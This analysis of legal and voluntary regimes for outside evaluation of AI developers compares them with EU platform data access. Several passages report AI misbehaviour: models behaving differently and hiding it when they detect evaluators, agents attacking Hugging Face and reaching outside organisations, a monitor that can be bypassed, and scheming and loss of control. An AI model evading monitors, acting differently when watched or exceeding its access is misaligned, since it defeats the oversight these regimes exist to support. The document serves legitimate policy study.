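Much of the work falls to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which in September 2025 was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. It encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator, which can more easily check matters such as a university's legal status. But the Irish regulator still makes the final decision, and researchers must apply separately for each service, so a comparison of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube would add three applications to its queue. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that poorly prepared applications delay everyone else's.

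As with public data, researchers can work anywhere but must study risks in the EU. A study of how Facebook affects elections in India would not qualify unless it also helped to explain a risk in the EU. Researchers can request data about people outside the EU if they show why they need it to study EU risks. In the Irish survey, 24% of respondents expected to ask for such data.

Finally, 43% of researchers in the survey were concerned about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that platforms have aligned themselves with the US government, which has cut research funding in related fields, and that both developments are part of a wider trend against independent scrutiny. This political climate may add to researchers' fears. There is no good evidence yet on how many applications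 this has prevented, but the DSA can only protect researchers from a platform's refusal. An American university that depends on federal grants may still decide not to apply for fear of losing them.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has a weaker version of the European right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to researchers who study online safety. The act itself gives researchers no data, and a government that lost interest could leave the power unused. If ministers did make regulations, they would have to decide who qualifies, what researchers can see and how to enforce access.

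US senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have required platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. American researchers can apply under the DSA if they study risks in Europe, but they have no equivalent federal right to data for studying the same platforms' effects at home.

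## Laws that require outside evaluation of AI developers

Outside evaluators have no general legal right to examine frontier AI models in Europe or the United States. But some laws now require developers to open their models to a public authority or hire an auditor. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate models itself. An Illinois law requires annual audits starting in 2028. California and New York mostly require developers to disclose what outside evaluation they use. Massachusetts and the US Congress are considering stricter rules.

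### Enacted: the AI Office's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models. It does not require them to hire outside evaluators. Instead, it gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as three steps:

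- Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts issues an alert about systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so the developer does not choose who examines it. The developer must provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Detailed rules on this access and on selecting experts took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The same rules protect confidential information and let the developer respond to preliminary findings before the Commission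 fines it. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. Officials could therefore learn far more from an evaluation than METR has usually been able to, while the public could learn less than it does from METR's reports.

A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Article 101, as the EU adopted it, applies the same limit to refusing information or access, though Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for these refusals.

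Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers' consent. In the spring, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to share Claude Mythos. IAPP reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the new powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

The AI Office may find it harder to use this access than to get it. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the spring, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

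### Voluntary: external evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice goes further than the AI Act on outside evaluation, but developers choose whether to sign it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Christoph named Meta as the most prominent company that had not. The Commission has told companies that do not sign to expect more requests for information.

Signatories of the Code agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.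 Developers might use the second exception often because there are so few qualified evaluators.

Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of evaluators "adequate free access" after a model's release to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both, where these exist. This is more access than most evaluators had in 2024, but it excludes incident records and models that a developer uses only internally.

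Signatories of the Code also agree not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model in good faith or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing weaknesses, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 set no such limit.

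The developer still chooses the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria. It gives the AI Office available outside reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and may publish only a summary of its own risk assessment. The European Commission has been consulting experts about how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. An evaluator that a developer rejects cannot enforce the Code and depends on the AI Office to ask the developer for an explanation.

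### The AI Office's first investigations

The AI Office began by requesting information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, August 26, 2026). The requests covered safety, security and training. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the subjects included "external evaluation". According to Nemko Digital, a compliance company, the AI Office asked what access developers give to external evaluators and how they follow up the evaluators' recommendations.

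On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed an EU inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and into Anthropic over a model that gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An evaluator working under a private agreement would have had to accept the original documents or withdraw.

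Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but several legal experts doubted it. If those experts are right, the Act is weakest before a model's release, when loss of control is most likely to begin. The Commission could still examine a model's risks if the developer later sells it. Its Scientific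 Panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation, held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI systems.

### Enacted: disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. But the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a published promise of outside evaluation is binding until the developer changes the framework.

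New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state requires an audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before regulators commit to rules that might not work. The report also says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

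Three states took steps towards outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but only Illinois required them.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in early July, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the audit requirement covers.

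California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations", which lawmakers hope will provide AI audits. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license such organisations and to recommend a law, which the legislature may consider in early 2027.

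The table compares what is already in place, including the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | AI Office evaluation | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | AI Office | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer |
| Who pays | Commission | Left to the two sides | Left to the two sides | Developer |
| What the developer must open | The model, including source code | Models on the market and their chains of thought | Nothing | Material for a compliance audit |
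| Who gets the full findings | Commission | Developer; AI Office if confidentiality allows | Whoever the contract names | At least the developer |
| What the public sees | No guaranteed report | A summary, and what evaluators publish | How far outsiders were involved | Audit results, under the law's publication rules |
| What follows a refusal | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Questions from the AI Office | Nothing, unless the developer breaks its own framework | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

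### Proposed: evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

*Senate No. 3224* (2026), a Massachusetts Senate amendment to an economic development bill, would require an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois, plus a much more demanding evaluation of the models themselves. The bill was still in conference between the two houses in early December.

Large developers would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models they sell and any internal models that are materially more capable. At least every 120 days, outside evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and how well the models can automate AI research.

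The evaluators would also review the developer's latest report and say whether its reasoning was rigorous, whether it left out important information, whether its redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with its conclusions. METR has done much of this at Anthropic's invitation.

Evaluators could see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models. They could ask relevant questions, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers. The developer could require evaluators to read documents on its premises without taking notes or making copies.

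The developer would choose the evaluator. The developer could pay the evaluator market rates only if the state had not set up another source of funding, and payment could not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to certify to the attorney general that it was independent of the developer, and disclose its funding. The attorney general would explore licensing evaluators and would arrange public or pooled funding if lawmakers provided money. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators' work.

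The evaluator would publish its own report within 30 days of giving it to the developer, with only the redactions that the law permits. This would help most with findings about internal models, which Transluce cannot publish under its agreement with OpenAI. But no public authority would receive the full evaluation under the amendment, and the attorney general would receive only a redacted copy of the annual audit. If a developer redacted too much, officials might have no complete copy to check. The amendment also sets no separate penalty for refusing access and leaves enforcement to the larger bill.

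PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal had divided Anthropic from other technology companies.

### Proposed: licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would create a national system. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

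The bill sets two levels of outside scrutiny, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

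An auditor could confirm that a company had run every test in its framework even if the tests were poor, but a verifier would have to judge whether they were good enough. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is hard to certify because evaluators have no settled way to estimate the probability that a model would escape control. A verifier might also have to make a non-technical judgement, such as whether faster medical research justifies a small chance of catastrophe.

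The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Verifiers would also examine risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

Very large developers would have to provide "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needs. They could impose only narrow confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would describe any material limits on its access in its report.

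The verifier would send a full report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, whereas Britain's AISI cannot trigger a similar suspension.

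The public would see a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, with the reasons for each kind of redaction. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the department to review a redaction they thought too broad. The public and the verifier could not request a review, and the bill does not give the verifier a right to publish its findings itself. The bill also exempts the reports from Freedom of Information Act requests.

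A company that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day, a much stronger deterrent than the Illinois penalties.

| | Massachusetts evaluation | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | Developer, unless the state arranges other funding | Developer | Developer, under federal conflict-of-interest rules |
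| What the developer must open | Necessary materials and its most capable models | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, with narrower confidentiality rules |
| Who gets the full report | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department | Developer and Commerce Department |
| What the public sees | Redacted report, published by the evaluator | Summary and redacted report, published by the developer | Summary and redacted report, published by the developer |
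| What follows a refusal | No separate penalty in the amendment | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

Because the company would choose its verifier, it could look for a lenient one. The bill partly counters this by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would issue the licences, so an administration could exclude evaluators it distrusted.

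The FRONTIER Act might also replace stricter state laws. Obernolte's office says the act would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Developers would benefit from one set of obligations, but evaluators could lose the publication right that Massachusetts proposes to give them.

### A duty to be audited is not a right of access

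An audit law requires a company to open its records to an outside auditor, whom the company usually hires. A right of access lets outsiders demand the evidence they need to answer their own questions. The EU's Digital Services Act includes both, requiring large platforms to pay for annual audits and to give data to researchers they did not choose.

The American laws and proposals contain only a duty to undergo outside assessment, not a duty to give other evaluators access. If OpenAI hired an accounting firm as its verifier under the FRONTIER Act, METR would have no more right to see OpenAI's models than before, and OpenAI could cite the compulsory assessment as a reason to turn other evaluators away. If California defines "AI audit" broadly for its register, a university group might also have to register before it could examine a developer.

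Audits are better suited than independent research to very sensitive material, because a company can show its training records to one vetted team far more safely than to every qualified scientist. But auditors take most of their questions from the law and the company's own framework. Independent researchers can study problems that neither covers, and can check whether the auditor was right.

The European Code of Practice comes closest to combining access with protection for evaluators. It calls on developers to publish criteria for evaluators who want access, and it protects those evaluators when they publish. Evaluators still have no legal right to access under the code, because the developer decides who meets the criteria.

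### The dispute over compulsory evaluation

Critics of compulsory audits argue that evaluators do not yet know how to do them well. Capitol Wolf reported that opponents in the Illinois debate objected to audits without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend to measure. Auditors under pressure to produce a report may therefore check what is easy to document, such as whether a committee met.

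Models make the problem worse by behaving differently depending on who seems to be examining them. In August, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor with a legal right to read every chain of thought could still miss the change in behaviour.

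This is a good reason not to treat a clean audit as a certificate of safety, but a weaker reason to leave evaluation voluntary, since METR and Apollo Research face the same difficulty under private agreements. The FRONTIER Act is also meant to avoid writing immature methods into law. Verifiers would propose and update their own methods, and the Commerce Department would approve the plans. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility one of the bill's main strengths.

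The shortage of qualified people is more serious. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which addressed essentially one question, took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or some 27 staff-weeks. If a law like the Massachusetts proposal required three evaluations of similar depth a year for each of six developers, the work would take roughly 500 staff-weeks, or about 11 people working full-time. Covering four kinds of risk would take more than 40 people.

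A field of a few hundred people could carry out compulsory evaluations, but not easily, because many of them work for governments or lack the right expertise. The work might also draw the best evaluators away from research into better methods. The delay until 2028 in Illinois gives the field time to grow, and the pooled funding proposed in Massachusetts would also help it grow.

Companies also fear leaks, so the proposals would let them keep evaluators on site and restrict their notes. But an evaluator who cannot take notes will struggle to compare this year's records with last year's, or to defend a disputed finding. Long periods on site might also make evaluators too friendly with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". That danger remains under a legal mandate if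 the company still chooses and pays the evaluators.

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it signed off on Enron's books. The collapse gave other auditors a strong reason to be careful, but the audits that the law required of Enron did not prevent investors from losing their money.

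Supporters of legal mandates have the stronger argument about what happens when a company stops cooperating. Developers could leave METR's joint pilot without saying so, and Anthropic could drop METR's planned check of how the company used its computing power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that reasonably needed records of that use could demand them, and the company would face daily penalties if it refused.

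## What the platform cases can and cannot show about AI

The table compares the arrangements for outside access to AI developers and online platforms, starting with those that rest on a company's consent.

| Regime | Basis | Independence | Scope | Publication freedom | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests before release | Agreement | OpenAI picks the tester | New model, for days or weeks | OpenAI must approve | No test |
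| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Agreement | Unpaid, by invitation | Internal report, sometimes more | Usually subject to veto | No review |
| METR's joint pilot | Agreement | Unpaid; companies volunteer | Internal models, written answers | Redactions, some unmarked | Silent exit |
| METR inside Anthropic | Agreement | Unpaid, on company premises | Internal data, interviews | Redactions, disclosed | Topic dropped, disclosed |
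| OpenAI's embedded pilot | Agreement | OpenAI picks the organisations | Agreed subjects, records and staff | Redactions; limits on internal models | For Transluce, a board committee |
| Britain's AISI | Agreement | Government body | Models before release | Publishes much, shares some privately | No legal remedy |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government agencies | Cyber abilities, up to 30 days | Up to the government | Political pressure |
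| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer picks evaluators | Models on the market | Protected, after a short delay | Questions from the AI Office |
| Twitter's academic programme, CrowdTangle | Company policy | Researchers set the questions | Public posts in bulk | Largely free | Access ends |
| Social Science One | Agreement | Academics oversee selection | Totals for web links | No approval by Facebook | No remedy |
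| Meta's 2020 election study | Agreement | Unpaid academics, Meta's data staff | Experiments on users' feeds | Redactions only | Request dropped |
| DSA, public data | Law | Platform screens researchers | What any visitor can see | No approval needed | Fine or lawsuit |
| DSA, non-public data | Law | Regulator vets researchers | Internal records, so far on paper | Duty to publish | Regulator decides |
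| EU AI Act | Law | AI Office picks experts | Models, including source code | No guaranteed report | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Law | Developer picks auditor | Compliance material | Results, under the law's rules | Up to $1 million at first |
| Massachusetts proposal | Bill | Developer picks evaluator | Necessary materials, internal models | Evaluator publishes | No separate penalty |
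| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developer picks licensed verifier | Records, staff and systems | Developer publishes redacted copy | Up to $1 million a day |

### What a law changes

Laws make the clearest difference in the last column. A company that declines an agreement usually risks only its reputation, but one that ignores a legal duty may have to answer to a regulator or a court.

If researchers lack legal protection, a company can also stop research that never needed its cooperation. In 2021, Facebook forced AlgorithmWatch to shut down a project that monitored Instagram, according to the group's *Call for Evidence*. AI developers have similar power over people who test their products. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended researchers' accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*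 (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

Negotiated access has sometimes gone further than statutory access. Meta let academics change what thousands of people saw on Facebook, which no researcher can demand under the DSA. At Anthropic, the METR researcher who tested the monitoring of internal agents found that changing one setting could route an agent's activity around the monitor. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

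Negotiated access can also grow during the work. OpenAI planned for two days on site in the Hugging Face investigation, but it agreed to more visits when METR and Redwood Research needed to clarify questions, and the evaluators spent six days there. Under the DSA, researchers have to specify the data they want before they have seen any of it, which *Seeing in the dark* describes as a problem of "unknown unknowns". They usually receive public content through platforms' research interfaces. OpenMined, which promotes its own technology for deeper access, calls this content a "superficial slice" in *DSA Article 40 after EDMO*.

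However, these are the best results of negotiation, and the table omits developers that never gave an evaluator access. A refusal under the DSA can lead to a complaint, a court ruling or a fine, all of which leave a record, while a developer can ignore an evaluator's email without leaving one. Anyone who compares the two kinds of access by their known cases will therefore tend to overrate negotiation.

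Law has improved the selection of researchers only where it takes the choice away from the company. A regulator vets applicants for platforms' non-public data, and the AI Office appoints its own experts. But platforms still screen applicants for public data, and *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) says this brings back many of the problems of "independence by permission". The American audit laws and bills also let the developer choose its auditor. Even a regulator can influence what researchers study. Participants at a workshop described in DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report* worried that fitting their proposals to regulators' priorities might improve their chances but compromise their independence.

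The right to publish depends just as much on how legislators write the law. The DSA protects it, but the AI Act lets the Commission withhold an evaluation, and the FRONTIER Act would let the developer decide whether to publish. Meta gave up its veto over publication in 2020, and Anthropic did the same for its embedded evaluators in 2026, although no law required either to do so.

Laws have improved the speed of access least. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* reports that some platforms took more than 200 days to respond to requests for public data. Researchers who received data often found it incomplete or inaccurate when they compared it with posts collected independently. Negotiated access can also be slow, as it was for Social Science One.

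### Other explanations

The legal basis cannot explain all of these differences, because companies' terms vary widely under the same law. Anthropic could veto METR's review in May 2026 but could only redact its assessment in November, and no new legal duty had forced the change. Meta's terms for researchers were more generous than X's, although the DSA applied equally to both.

Companies probably grant deep access partly because they want credibility. Facebook announced Social Science One soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and OpenAI let METR investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies needed someone else to vouch for them. But Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings than when scrutiny is most needed. The motive can also fade. Meta has not updated the Social Science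 One dataset since 2022.

Public alarm can lead companies to expand or restrict outside access, depending on what caused it. Facebook restricted researchers' access after an outsider misused data in the Cambridge Analytica case. OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators more access after the Hugging Face attack, which came from inside OpenAI. If an evaluator leaked a dangerous model, developers would have much the same reason to restrict outside access that Facebook had in 2018.

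Privacy law helps explain why platform access is slow, since researchers must show that they can protect users' data. Harrington and Vermeulen note that much research on AI models involves no personal data, so this reason for delay is weaker for AI. An evaluator who tests whether a model would sabotage a piece of software needs no data about the model's users. But privacy still matters if the evaluator studies how people use the model, because people often tell chatbots things they would not post publicly.

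The value of a company's secrets seems to affect what evaluators can publish more than what they can see. METR's heavily redacted November assessment is the clearest example. Even with a law, companies and evaluators would argue about which details count as trade secrets, because the DSA and the FRONTIER Act both protect them.

Much of the European regime is also very new. Comparing METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 with the first year of a European procedure would be unfair, because negotiated access to AI models began badly too, with METR's limited tests of GPT-4 in 2023. The right to public data is more than three years old, so its shortcomings are harder to excuse on these grounds.

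The legal basis for access therefore explains fairly well what happens after a refusal, but it is a poor explanation for the depth of access. There are too few cases to separate the other causes with much confidence, especially since alarm and the wish for credibility usually occur together.

### Where the analogy fails

Several authors have already treated the DSA as a model for AI. Harrington and Vermeulen proposed that an independent body, not the developer, should decide which researchers get privileged access to AI models. They thought this might require a law, because developers had been reluctant to give Britain's institute access before release. They also pointed to the narrow grounds on which the DSA lets platforms object to a request. The US government report *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from NTIA, also mentioned the DSA.

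*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows the DSA's way of settling disputes. A company that objected to an evaluator's request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make the final decision. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in how such a system develops.

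These proposals rely on the text of the DSA, not on its results. Harrington and Vermeulen wrote more than a year before researchers could apply through the portal, and Kalkar and colleagues wrote when there was still no good evidence that anyone had received non-public data. The DSA is a precedent for writing such a procedure into law, but its results do not yet show that the procedure works.

The two kinds of research also differ greatly in what they study. Platform researchers mostly study records of past behaviour, so posts from a January election are still good evidence about that election in December. AI evaluators study systems that change from month to month, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

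Suppose a researcher had applied to study Claude Opus 4.6 on its launch day in February 2026, and the application had taken the 33 weeks that a DSA request for non-public data can take. Access would have begun in late September, more than three months after Anthropic launched the more advanced Fable 5.

Delay also does more harm if a risk can arise before release. A study of foreign manipulation that comes too late for one election may still help regulators prepare for the next, but an evaluation that comes after a model has escaped its developer's control cannot undo the harm.

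AI evaluators may also need access to more valuable things than platform researchers do. A platform that shares a million posts still has its business, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself. Evaluators who work inside a developer also pick up knowledge that nobody could list in a formal data request. Charnock and colleagues mention overheard conversations and engineers' unwritten knowledge of how to improve an agent. Locking the data in a secure system would not stop an evaluator from remembering these things. Too many safeguards can also make an analysis unfeasible, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Non-Public Data Access for Researchers* warns of even for platform data.

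There are many more platform researchers than AI evaluators. Neutral vetting is very useful for choosing among many unfamiliar applicants, but less useful when only a handful of organisations can do the work.

A small field also has fewer people to catch its mistakes. In the platform cases, other academics noticed that users were missing from Social Science One's dataset and found a problem in the 2020 election study. AI evaluators might all overlook the same problems. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think alike about risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture".

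The field of independent evaluators is small partly because developers choose whom to admit. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of outside testers for GPT-4 was biased towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. A right of access might make the field larger and more diverse, though new evaluators would still need money and training.

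The analogy works better for developers' records. Incident reports, training transcripts and logs of what internal agents did document past events, much as a platform's moderation logs do, and they remain useful after the next model appears. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, which suit periodic deep assessments, from fast-changing systems, which need continuous monitoring. A procedure that took months would be too slow to test a model before release, but it could still reveal that a developer had ignored several earlier warnings.

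### Would a mandate set a floor or a ceiling?

The best argument against mandates is that they could end the candor that makes voluntary access valuable. A developer that invites METR in wants a credible report, so it has some reason to answer questions that no contract requires it to answer. In 2025, for example, Anthropic corrected its own sabotage report after questions from METR. Under a mandate, such an admission might help a regulator justify a fine. Lawyers would have good reason to tell staff to provide only what the law required, and no evaluator would receive more than that.

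Evaluators might also settle for checking what is easy to document. Brundage and colleagues strongly favour audits, but they say one of the most urgent challenges is preventing a "checkbox exercise".

Developers might also write less down, for fear of having to hand it over in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Private agreements already carry this risk, but frequent compulsory reports would create more documents for opponents to demand.

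Platforms' behaviour gives some support to the argument that legal duties to share data lead companies to share less voluntarily. X, for instance, interpreted its duties as narrowly as it could. But Facebook and Twitter had both cut back voluntary access before the DSA's duty to share public data began, so it is hard to show that the law had this effect.

Supporters of mandates can reply that a law may set minimum requirements without stopping companies from going further. In the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, formal requests followed voluntary disclosure. Minimum requirements could also help the companies that cooperate most. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that volunteers for embedded assessment takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. If the law required assessments of both, the competitor could no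 longer avoid those risks through secrecy.

Other industries combine legal mandates with deep access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the national bank regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. Because these inspectors work for the government, they are a better precedent for the AI Office's evaluations than for Illinois's audits, in which the developer hires the auditor.

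Whether developers would give evaluators more access than a mandate requires depends on why they admit evaluators today. If customers and governments came to treat a compliance audit as sufficient proof of safety, a developer would gain little from also inviting a more demanding evaluator. The platform cases cannot settle this question, because voluntary access to platforms was already declining when the DSA took effect, whereas voluntary access to AI developers is growing. The objection that a mandate would discourage voluntary access applies mainly to developers that already cooperate, because a developer that admits no evaluators has no voluntary access to withdraw.

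## Designing an outside assessment of loss-of-control risk

The contract or law governing an outside assessment has to specify who picks the evaluator, what the evaluator can see and when, how it protects secrets, and what happens if it finds something bad. The published proposals differ on many of these points, partly because they differ on what an assessment is for.

### Investigate or verify?

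In October 2026, METR proposed voluntary assessments of developers, with evidence the public could read. METR would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. It would also ask whether the developer's internal agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

Cotra had argued for this kind of work in September. Cotra considers companies' safety claims too vague and incomplete to verify, and wants evaluators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

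Published evidence would let outsiders judge the evaluators. Cotra expects it would also let developers learn from each other's precautions, which they struggle to do privately for legal and social reasons, and let scientists outside the industry join the debate about safety standards. These scientists would also suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from fast progress, so they might favour different trade-offs between safety and speed.

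Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes the opposite starting point, and has evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
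2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

These claims depend on each other. A company that can't detect subversion will record no attempts, so the third claim is only as reliable as the fourth. The fourth may be false if the first is, because training that rewards subversion might also teach the model to hide its reasoning. An evaluator who checked the third claim against the company's logs alone could easily approve it by mistake.

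In practice the two approaches would overlap a lot. Apollo's list supplies some of the precise claims that Cotra finds missing, and an evaluator would have to investigate to disprove a claim like "never attempted". They differ most when an evaluator notices a danger that no claim covers. Cotra's investigator would pursue it, while a verifier might consider it out of scope. But a developer's definite claims can be proved wrong, and readers can compare companies that make the same ones.

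Supporters of mandatory audits object that a voluntary scheme misses the companies that most need auditing. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before setting up nuclear inspections. Cotra would presumably reply that inspectors need standards to inspect against, and that nobody yet knows what the standards for loss of control should be.

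However, Cotra also thinks that lasting safety will probably require shared standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, so the disagreement is largely about what should come first. A legislature could now require developers to admit investigators and let them publish evidence, and decide later what counts as safe enough. This seems better than waiting for developers to volunteer or certifying them against immature standards, though they would still dispute which evidence the law covered.

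### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

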